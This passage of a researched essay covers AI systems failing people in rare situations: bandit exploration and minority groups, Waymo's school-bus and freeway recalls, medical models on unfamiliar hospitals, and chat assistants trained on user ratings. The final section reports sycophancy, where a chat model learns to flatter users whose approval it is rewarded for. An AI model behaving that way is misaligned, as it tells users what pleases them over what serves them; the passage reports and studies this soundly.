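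The difference probably arises because the algorithm used a patient's age but not their race. Patients of different races often had identical inputs, so a dose tested on one was directly informative about the other. Patients in the two age groups could never have identical inputs, so the algorithm could not learn about one group from the other in this way.

These results are encouraging, especially for race, but they describe what the system approaches over a very long run. The calculation also assumes that a simple linear formula predicts the right dose.

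### Can a majority make things worse?

Under the policy that minimizes total losses from experimentation, no group in Baek and Farias's model does worse than it would alone. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a group is worse off than it would be alone. A navigation system sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom one, but 5% of the minority can use either.

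When everyone uses the system, UCB has far more data about the top bridge, so it directs drivers who can take either bridge to the bottom one to learn more about it. If only the minority used the system, UCB would have more data about the bottom bridge and would direct those same drivers to the top one. The majority's presence therefore hurts the minority if the top bridge is better and helps it if the bottom one is. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes, because the data cannot reliably show which case applies.

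Baek and Farias reply that the example depends on a fixed time horizon. The gap between the bridges is 1/√*T*, so it shrinks as the planned run gets longer and stays just too small to detect. If the gap is fixed and the run continues, the system eventually learns which bridge is better, and in the long run the majority's presence can only help.

The total harm is small. With a million drivers, taking the wrong bridge loses a driver 0.001 on a scale where a good trip counts as 1. About 2,500 drivers have a choice of bridge, so sending all of them the wrong way loses 2.5 in total. But people in a rare context may never reach the long run, so a theorem about long-run results gives them little assurance.

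Raghavan and colleagues also show that the problem nearly disappears if the data is diverse enough. Ordinary variation between users then provides the information that deliberate exploration would have, so the system can choose whatever currently looks best for each person.

### Which products actually experiment?

Bandit algorithms are common in online services. Rombach, Liberali and Li (2025), in *Ethical Bandits*, name Amazon, LinkedIn and Google as users of one popular type. In their simulation with Yahoo news data, a bandit without access to readers' group membership ended up serving the majority with a score of 0.98 out of 1 and a 12% minority with 0.46. When they made the groups equal in size, the former minority got 1.00 and the former majority 0.69. These scores come from the end of the run, when most of the learning was over, so they mainly reflect how optimizing average performance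 neglects small groups, rather than the losses users bore from exploration.

Medicine experiments openly but rarely uses bandits. Berry describes fifteen trials inspired by them and says such designs are still a small minority. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes the uptake of adaptive trials as minimal.

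Many other products learn mostly by observing. Deliberate exploration is expensive and risky in the short term, as Raghavan and colleagues point out, and it needs technical support and management's approval. A sensible self-driving car company has its cars drive as well as they can and learns from what goes wrong, rather than trying a worse manoeuvre near a pedestrian to see what happens.

The Nash solution is not much use for such a system. In the bandit model, the developer can move a test from A to B because both can try the same option, but a pedestrian who walks cannot take on the risk that the system will fail to recognise a woman who pushes her wheelchair backward. The developer still chooses where to release the system first, and that choice is a form of exploration.

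### When a group is too small to learn from

A small group that learns alone has to experiment on a larger share of its members than a large group does. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) shows that the best size for a trial grows with the square root of the population that stands to benefit. In one example, a new treatment is compared with an old one that works half the time, and the best trial for a population of 100 has nine patients. By the square-root rule, a population of 10,000 would need about 100 patients, or about 1% of the population instead of 9%.

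*N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* describes a "trial benefit paradox" in which every patient with a disease joins a trial that splits them evenly between two treatments, so half get the worse one and nobody is left to benefit from the answer. For Tay–Sachs disease, which affects fewer than 50 newborns a year in the United States, Berry would drop randomisation and give each promising new treatment to all available patients until the death rate shows that the treatment is no improvement.

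Sharing data with a larger group may not be enough either. Suppose group A in the three-option example has only 50 encounters. Even if all of them were tests of option 1, the uncertainty in its estimated value (the standard error) would be 0.14, which is more than the gap of 0.1 that A needs to detect. Group B can test option 1 too, but it needs only about 125 tests to see that the option is far worse than B's alternative. Those tests leave an uncertainty of 0.09, almost as large as A's gap. To detect that gap reliably, B would have to run well over a thousand more tests, each adding 0.4 to its regret. A policy that minimises total regret would never assign those tests, because A has only 50 encounters in which to use the answer.

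## What have driverless cars shown about rare situations on the road?

The best public record of an AI system encountering rare situations comes from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By October 2025 its cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. A fleet that drives this far comes across unusual situations all the time, and federal recall rules require Waymo to describe its faults in public, which few other AI developers have to do.

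### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, such as flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm, and stay stopped while children get on or off. The Austin school district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, complained in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo's cars treated the bus like an ordinary stop sign, stopping and then driving on, and that some didn't stop at all.

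NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 because of a media report from Atlanta. On September 22, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel had stopped at a side street and then driven around the front of a school bus, close to children who were getting off. Given how far the fleet had driven, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Austin had better records than most cities because its school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated November 20, the district's lawyers wrote that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week. In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving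 from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo "disagreed", according to Hafezizadeh.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its cars could drive on when they were waiting for a school bus. The software has a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A waiting car could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. The feature was older than the release and had not caused this behaviour before, so on Waymo's account the update made the cars mishandle a rare situation they used to handle correctly.

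Atlanta's figures don't fit this account well. A spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the city's schools had recorded nine passings since May 2025, although later news reports give six. If any of the nine happened in the spring, the August release can't have caused those.

Waymo installed its fix between November 5 and 17. On December 10 it filed a software recall of 3,067 vehicles, which was mostly a legal notice because every car already had the update. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company also believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers.

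The district wasn't convinced. It pointed out that five of the 19 passings came after Waymo's November 5 letter assuring it that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may have been running the old software until November 17. Later violations are stronger evidence. In early December Hafezizadeh offered Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, and the district's staff did whatever Waymo's engineers asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News. By mid-January the district had counted 24 passings.

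### The wrong answer from Michigan

One of those later passings, on January 12, 2026, has an unusually detailed public record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't issue rules, published a preliminary account titled *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before eight in the morning, in clear weather, a bus had stopped to pick up students on a five-lane street. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

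Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo, still stopped, sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver went past. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed, and nobody was hurt.

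Six vehicles broke the law, and five of them had human drivers. The sixth, a Waymo, performed better than the others until a person gave it false information. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its investigation also covers the other Austin incidents, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

### Did the fix work eventually?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, a formal check on whether a past recall had fixed the cars' school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to the Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, according to the regulator's filing cited in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo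 School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March".

Both statements can be true. Austin's own count was 19 passings before November 20 and only five from then to mid-January. So NHTSA's incidents must either include many from later months, other cities or Waymo's internal records, or leave out many of the early ones.

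Even if most of the passings came after the fix, that wouldn't prove the fix did nothing, because the period after it was longer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the completed fix, and perhaps 12 to 16 weeks of school between the fix and some point in March. If the passings did stop in March, and more than half of them came after the fix, the weekly number fell by less than half. That is a poor result for a recall remedy, though growth in the fleet or closer scrutiny could account for some of it.

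The absence of citations since March is more encouraging. Even at the slower winter pace, about 20 more weeks of school should have produced a dozen in Austin alone, where every bus has a camera, so zero is very unlikely to be luck. But a passing leads to a citation only if somebody notices it. The first one that Waymo traced to the fault, in September 2025, never led to a citation, and in cities without bus cameras the count depends on bystanders. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the reports came from Austin because Austin had the cameras. The district had raised its own reporting rate to nearly 100%, compared with 1% in the earlier example.

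### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

Waymo's other recalls of 2026 also concern situations that make up very little of its driving. On April 20 an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down, and drove into the water. No one was hurt, The Next Web (2026) reports. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* covers both generations of its driving system then in use. The company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy while engineers worked on the software.

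Errors around closed freeway lanes have been harder to fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* lists six events in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had some mitigations in place, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, The Washington Times (2026) reports, and again limited freeway driving.

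By October, Waymo's cars were back on freeways and the problem with closed lanes returned. Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. A day after three cars entered an active construction zone, another tried to overtake police officers holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder before they cut it off. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it from all of the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

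The company has since recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles twice on the same day, once for the closed lanes and once because cars failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. At the end of November it was still working on a fix for the second fault.

These cases mostly put third parties at risk: children at bus stops, road crews, and police officers on foot or in patrol cars. Waymo's passengers on the freeway shared some of the danger, but they had chosen to ride. Nobody was hurt in the school bus passings, the San Antonio flood or the autumn freeway incidents. In a separate case on January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened another investigation.

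Leaving the freeways protects road workers immediately, whatever state the software is in. It narrows the operational design domain, the conditions in which a company intends its system to drive. Waymo and customers whose trips take longer bear the burden. A fleet that avoids closed lanes also collects no data on them, so the company has to learn from supervised drives, test tracks or simulation before it returns to the freeways.

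In Austin, the same kind of withdrawal would have meant giving up a little over eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours. California's regulator could order cars off the freeway, but the school district could only request a withdrawal and threaten to sue.

### Why did the fixes fail?

In the school bus, freeway and San Antonio cases, the software seems to have had part of the information it needed and to have acted on a rule that makes sense in ordinary traffic. In the original school bus fault, by Waymo's account, the cars were stopped or stopping for the bus when a second rule, about staying out of the way, overrode the first. More pictures of stopped school buses would not obviously have prevented that, so a lack of examples to learn from doesn't explain the fault very well. One of the two causes Waymo gave in June for the freeway recall was that the software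 put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The car in San Antonio slowed down for the water, so it had presumably detected something too.

More plausibly, the tests before release included too few stopped school buses. A version that drives past them ought to fail any test that includes many, but the August version went out to the whole fleet.

Recognition may also have been a problem by January. The car on January 12 had a clear view in daylight and still had to request help determining whether the signals were active. Koopman would expect this kind of trouble from a system that learns to drive end to end, with one trained model handling everything from camera image to steering. A stop sign means one thing on a post and another on the side of a bus, and the model encounters the first far more often. He adds that nobody outside Waymo knows whether this was the cause.

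Another concern is that the parking lot was the wrong setting for collecting the data. Using seven makes of bus helps the software learn what flashing lights and stop arms look like. But the fault in the recall depended on what the software expected other road users to do, and a parking lot has no oncoming traffic, impatient drivers or children running for the bus. A session there could go perfectly without covering cases like the one in Atlanta, where the car came out of a side street, or the one on January 12, when it faced the bus across several lanes while other cars drove through the gap.

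It is hard to say how much this mattered. We would expect the two or three violations that followed either if the session didn't help or if its results hadn't yet reached the cars. The session also involved only two vehicles for four hours, which is very little compared with a fleet that drives two million miles a week.

The third possible cause is human error in remote assistance. Remote assistants handle cases the software can't settle alone, which will often be rare ones, so their mistakes fall largely on people in rare situations. Even a low error rate can lead to regular violations. Suppose a city's fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week and asks for help with one in ten. If assistants get 1% of those questions wrong and every error is a false "No", one car a week drives past a bus, which is close to the rate in Austin that winter.

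The two possible errors also have very different consequences. A false "Yes" keeps an empty taxi waiting for another minute, while a false "No" sends it past a line of children. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car moves off, and accept some unnecessary waiting. Before the January incident, NHTSA had already asked Waymo by what criteria the software or a remote assistant may decide to proceed when a school bus has stopped (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent on December 3, 2025).

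The wrong answer is the best documented of the three explanations, but it is documented in only one incident. It can't explain the passings before November, which Waymo blames on the update, and there is no public evidence of how many later passings involved an assistant.

### Safer on average

Overall, however, Waymo says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) also quotes the company's claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Comparisons like these usually divide the number of crashes by the distance driven and compare the result with an estimate for human drivers on similar roads. The human estimate is less certain because people don't report every minor crash, but it is more reliable for serious ones. Even if Waymo's numbers are off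 by a factor of two or three, the advantage is large.

Rare situations barely affect an average of this kind, though. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over the distance a fleet has driven, one of them at a stopped school bus. If the fleet injures eight, three of them at stopped school buses, its overall injury rate is 92% lower than that of human drivers, but its rate at stopped school buses is three times as high.

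Crash counts also leave out incidents that end without a crash, which so far include every time a driverless car has passed a school bus. The lack of collisions in 24 passings is limited evidence of safety, because there would be an 8% chance of seeing none even if one passing in ten led to a collision. The real risk must be far lower than one in ten, because Austin's human drivers pass its buses a little over 7,000 times a year and would otherwise cause about 700 collisions annually.

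The software also keeps changing. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, before the release that caused the school bus fault. Koopman argues that if the fault was new, safety over those miles did not predict safety around school buses afterwards. This is right about school buses but probably too harsh on the whole record, because most of a driving system's behavior stays the same from one release to the next.

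A fairer test would compare Waymo with human drivers at school buses specifically. Waymo said in December 2025 that it was better than human drivers, while Koopman's rough estimate is that it was perhaps ten times worse. The answer depends on what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. In Austin, seven thousand passings over 36 weeks of school is about 190 a week, and Waymo's 1.5 a week is 0.8% of that. Waymo's cars were as bad as other drivers if they made up 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and ten times worse if they made up 0.08%, which would match Koopman's estimate. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to settle the question.

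One of Koopman's readers asks whether cars that are worse in a few rare cases would be worth accepting if they led to many fewer deaths overall. A schoolchild in Austin might be safer overall with such cars. The child meets a stopped school bus twice a day and ordinary traffic the rest of the time, so fewer pedestrian crashes elsewhere could outweigh some extra danger at the bus door. The tradeoff is worse for a road worker, who spends whole shifts behind traffic cones.

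But Waymo could have kept most of the benefit without imposing the extra risk. Koopman points out that it could have put safety drivers in its Austin cars, or avoided school buses by using the online apps that track them. As far as he knows, it did neither.

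## What happens when medical prediction models meet unfamiliar hospitals and patients?

A medical test can have the same error rates everywhere and still be far less useful where a disease is rare. The test in the earlier example of a clinic and a general practice had 90% sensitivity (it flagged 90% of ill patients) and 90% specificity (it cleared 90% of healthy ones). When 10% of patients are ill, 50% of its alarms are correct, but when only 1% are ill, about 8% are. To bring that 8% back up to 50%, the test would have to flag only 9 of every 990 healthy patients instead of 99, which requires a specificity of 99.1%.

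### A contest with realistic rarity

Researchers often test medical AI on image sets in which disease is much more common than in practice. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest, RARE25, that avoided this. It concerned Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that follows long-term acid reflux. Well under 1% of patients a year develop cancer, so doctors inspect the lining with a camera from time to time, hoping to catch abnormal growth while it is easy to treat.

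The organisers gave the teams 3,095 images from two Dutch hospitals, 158 of which showed early cancer or precancerous growth. They withheld another 26,408 images from 12 hospitals for testing. About 12% of the test images showed disease. To get closer to what a doctor sees, the organisers also drew a thousand samples from the test set, each with one diseased image for every hundred healthy ones. Each model had to detect 90% of the diseased images, and the organisers ranked the models by the share of flagged images that were diseased.

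On the full test set, 32% of the winning model's alarms were correct. With one diseased image per hundred healthy ones, 3.5% were correct, or about 27 false alarms for every real one, and none of the 11 teams reached 4%. The winning model flagged roughly a quarter of the healthy images in both cases, and only the proportion of diseased images had changed.

A model that raises many false alarms may still be useful, since a false alarm may only mean a second look, and doctors also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. But a doctor who has dismissed 27 alarms in a row may dismiss the next one too. Every team's model found the obvious growths, but the models did worst on the faint early ones, which are the reason for doing these examinations.

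Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this. A University of York team's model correctly classified 97% of the training images held out for checking, but it missed a third of the diseased ones. Labeling every image healthy would have been 95% accurate.

Besides rarity, the runner-up's model had to contend with unfamiliar hospitals. A common measure of a model's quality is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The runner-up's model averaged 0.95 on held-out images from the two training hospitals but got 0.77 on a separate set that included other hospitals.

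### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the leading seller of electronic health records to American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but an outside validation in 2021, led by Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan, and several later ones found that the model did poorly. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled three studies with about 920,000 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

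One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected that suspicion.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It beat the old version at every site, but not equally well.

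| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that are right at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The model performed best at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital that treats many poor and uninsured patients. Michigan and Oregon are large academic centers that take complicated cases. More of their patients develop sepsis during a long stay, which is harder to predict than sepsis in someone who has just arrived at the emergency department. Wong and colleagues checked age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no sign that any of these alone made the model much better or worse. So the model may work worst for patients with unusual illnesses at large academic centers, rather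 than for the groups people usually worry about.

A hospital can't simply copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't back yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%. A hospital with a slow laboratory would presumably have more such patients.

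Installing a fix takes time too. In August 2025, three years after the second version came out, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first. In the earlier examples, the risk ended when the developer corrected the fault, but here it remains at each hospital until it upgrades.

Like sepsis models, models that predict acute kidney injury often do worse on patients from elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1, and that only a third of the studies had tested for this. Better models may lose less. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, neural networks scored about 0.96 on one outside dataset when detecting an injury with no lead time, while two simpler models scored below 0.7. All the models did much worse when predicting the injury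 three days ahead.

### Why overall accuracy can miss a decline

Suppose a model is right about 85% of a hospital's patients, and its accuracy then drops to 65% for a group that makes up 5% of them. Overall accuracy falls by one point, to 84%. If the hospital checks 1,000 patients before the change and 1,000 after, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so the hospital couldn't distinguish the drop from chance. Only about 50 patients in each sample belong to the group, but accuracy for them falls by 20 points, with a standard error of about 8, so the change is easier to detect by checking the group separately.

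This works only if the hospital knows which group to look at. If it tests a hundred groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about five false alarms even when nothing has changed. With a standard strict enough to prevent them, the hospital would need about 100 patients from the group in each period, or 2,000 patients overall, to have even a 50% chance of catching the 20-point drop.

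### Finding the group and the cause

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, propose a method called SHIFT that searches for the group in which a model's performance has declined, and then for the reason. The user sets the minimum group size and the smallest decline that matters. SHIFT uses part of the data to find the group that seems to have the largest decline and the rest to test whether that decline is real, because a pattern that arose by chance in one part is unlikely to appear in the other.

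The method separates two sources of decline. Let *Z*₀(*x*) be the model's average error at the old hospital for patients with characteristics *x*, and *Z*₁(*x*) the same at the new hospital. Write E₀ and E₁ for averages over the old and new hospitals' patients. For a group *A*, the rise in error is

(E₁[*Z*₀ | *A*] − E₀[*Z*₀ | *A*]) + E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀ | *A*].

The part in round brackets measures the effect of covariate shift, where the new hospital has more of the kinds of patients the model already did badly on. The last term measures the effect of what Singh and colleagues call outcome shift (called concept shift earlier), where the model now does worse on the same kind of patient.

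Suppose half of a group at the old hospital are simple cases with a 10% error rate and half are complex cases with a 30% error rate, for an average of 20%. At the new hospital, 80% are complex, which alone would raise the average to 26%. If the error rate for complex cases also rises to 40%, the average is 34%. The change in case mix (covariate shift) accounts for 6 points of the increase, and the higher error rate for complex cases (outcome shift) accounts for the other 8.

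If either effect is large enough in some group, SHIFT tests whether a change in one variable, or a small set of variables, could alone account for the decline across all the groups. Any variable or set that passes is a possible cause for a person to investigate.

Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from an academic hospital to predict which patients would return unexpectedly after discharge. They then tested it on data from a safety-net hospital, using about 7,000 records from each. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the safety-net hospital's patients. If that group was about as common at the academic hospital, it accounts for nearly all of the decline.

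SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as the main suspected cause of the decline in the model's performance. The researchers found that these visits were counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the count, covariate shift no longer caused a significant decline in any group. The model did not need retraining, and retraining it without finding the error might have trained it to compensate for bad data.

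In another experiment, a model built on census data from Nebraska had to predict who in Louisiana had public health insurance. Retraining it for everyone raised its overall AUROC from 0.69 to 0.73, but left one group at 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A developer who checked only the overall figure would have missed this. Retraining it only for the group and variables that SHIFT had identified gave 0.75 overall and 0.66 for the group that general retraining had harmed. The estimates for that group are very uncertain (its 0.42 could plausibly be anything from 0.25 to 0.59), so they suggest a risk without measuring it precisely.

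SHIFT is not well suited to rare contexts. The groups it found in these two experiments made up 42% and 51% of the new data. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each place and a minimum group size of 5%, it detected a harmful covariate shift 94% of the time and a harmful outcome shift only 56% of the time. A context that makes up one case in 20,000 is far too rare for it to test.

### What valid monitoring requires

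A hospital that wants to catch such declines has to keep checking after installation. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that the checks should be formal tests with known error rates. The hospital decides in advance how large a decline it will tolerate and what rates of false alarms and missed declines it can accept. It then tests whether the incoming data has changed and, if so, whether performance has fallen by more than the tolerated amount. If performance has fallen that far, the hospital identifies the affected patients, collects correct answers for them and adjusts the model. A hospital that tests many groups or tests every month also has to correct for the number of tests.

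Dolin and colleagues describe current practice as clinicians occasionally checking average performance by hand. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

The main obstacle is getting the correct answers, which often come late or are expensive to collect. Hospital records are also sometimes misleading. Wong and colleagues, like many researchers, counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, that patient counts as healthy, and the lack of an alarm counts as correct. The hospital's error count therefore omits the patients it most needs to know about. An alarm can also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which makes the alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect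 was limited in their study because sepsis rates did not change when the new version was introduced.

### Which hospitals check?

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about this every year. In 2024, 71% of those using predictive AI had checked all or most of their models for accuracy on their own patients, up from 63% in 2023. The share that had checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Hospitals differ a good deal, however. The last three columns of the table show the share of hospitals using predictive AI that did each check for all or most of their models.

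| Hospitals, 2024 | Use predictive AI | Checked accuracy | Checked bias | Monitor after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Healthcare Dive reports that in the 2023 survey, hospitals with high operating margins were also more likely to check for both accuracy and bias. Paige Nong, who led the study of that survey, says in McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, that many richer hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house. Rural and poorer hospitals tend to buy off-the-shelf models, which may suit a very different population.

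According to the table, 56% of rural hospitals use predictive AI and 40% of those haven't checked most of their models for accuracy, so roughly 22% of all rural hospitals rely on largely unchecked models. The estimates are similar for urban hospitals (20%), independent hospitals (22%) and hospitals in systems (21%). But 61% of urban hospitals use predictive AI and have checked most of their models, compared with 34% of rural ones. The remaining 44% of rural hospitals have no predictive AI, so their patients avoid its errors but also miss any benefit.

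Being rural may not itself be why some hospitals use predictive AI less. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the 2025 survey, which put use of predictive AI at 69% under a broader definition. After they adjusted for other characteristics, a rural location made practically no difference. Hospitals that belonged to a system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI, those with Epic's software were 21 points more likely, and those in the top fifth for operating margins were 13 points more likely. Critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, were 8 points less likely to use it.

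Rural hospitals may catch up in using AI tools before they catch up in checking them. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that a $50 billion federal program is about to bring many AI tools to rural areas, with little evidence that they improve care or health there. The tools might work nearly as well there as they do elsewhere. *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use* found that a model predicting which new mothers will need hospital care had only slightly lower discrimination for rural patients. But a hospital that doesn't check how a tool performs on its own patients wouldn't know if the results were much worse.

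Money alone won't solve this for the smallest hospitals. Suppose one treats 1,000 patients a year, of whom 20 develop sepsis, and its model catches 12 of them. The model's true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 40% to 80%, and the hospital would need years of data to narrow that range. It also has few past cases for tuning the model, a step taken by all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Small hospitals could pool their records, but the combined results might hide a fault peculiar to one of them, such as a miscounted emergency visit.

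## What happens when chat assistants learn from their users' reactions?

The developer of a chat assistant can often see within seconds how a user reacted to an answer, whereas a hospital may wait weeks to find out whether a prediction was right. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, complain, rephrase the question or say thank you. These reactions are free and plentiful, but they measure whether the user liked the answer, and people can like answers that are bad for them.

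### From a reaction to a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user ratings can enter ChatGPT's training. The reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model and determine how much a thumbs-up matters.

A follow-up message says more than a thumb does. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, have a model rewrite an unsatisfactory answer using the user's complaint, and then train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewrite. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the answer it already gave.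 If *x* is the conversation up to a token *y*, and *o* is the user's next message, the training signal for that token is

log [ *π*(*y* | *x*, *o*) / *π*(*y* | *x*) ],

where *π* is the probability that the model assigns. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Suppose the model gave the first extra word a probability of 40% before it saw the complaint and 10% afterwards. The signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes the extra word less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing.

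### Whose reactions are missing?

Jin and colleagues used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 26.5% of the messages, users tried again with a correction or clarification, and in only 1.25% did they express praise. After the fifth turn, 83% were corrections. But the average conversation lasted only two or three turns, so much of this feedback comes from persistent users, and people who leave after a useless answer are not counted among the corrections.

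Filtering narrows the group further. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback. For their main results, Kleine Buening and colleagues used roughly 3% of WildChat's conversations, chosen for signs of feedback. Training on these conversations raised one model's win rate on a standard test from 49.3% to 51.9%, compared with 50.7% for a random sample of the same size. Developers therefore have a good reason to drop users who give little feedback.

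There is little public data on which groups give the feedback, but people who don't use an assistant can't rate it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Judging by users' names, the male share of users is highest in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. Any feedback from those countries probably underrepresents women.

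### An experiment with users who reward harm

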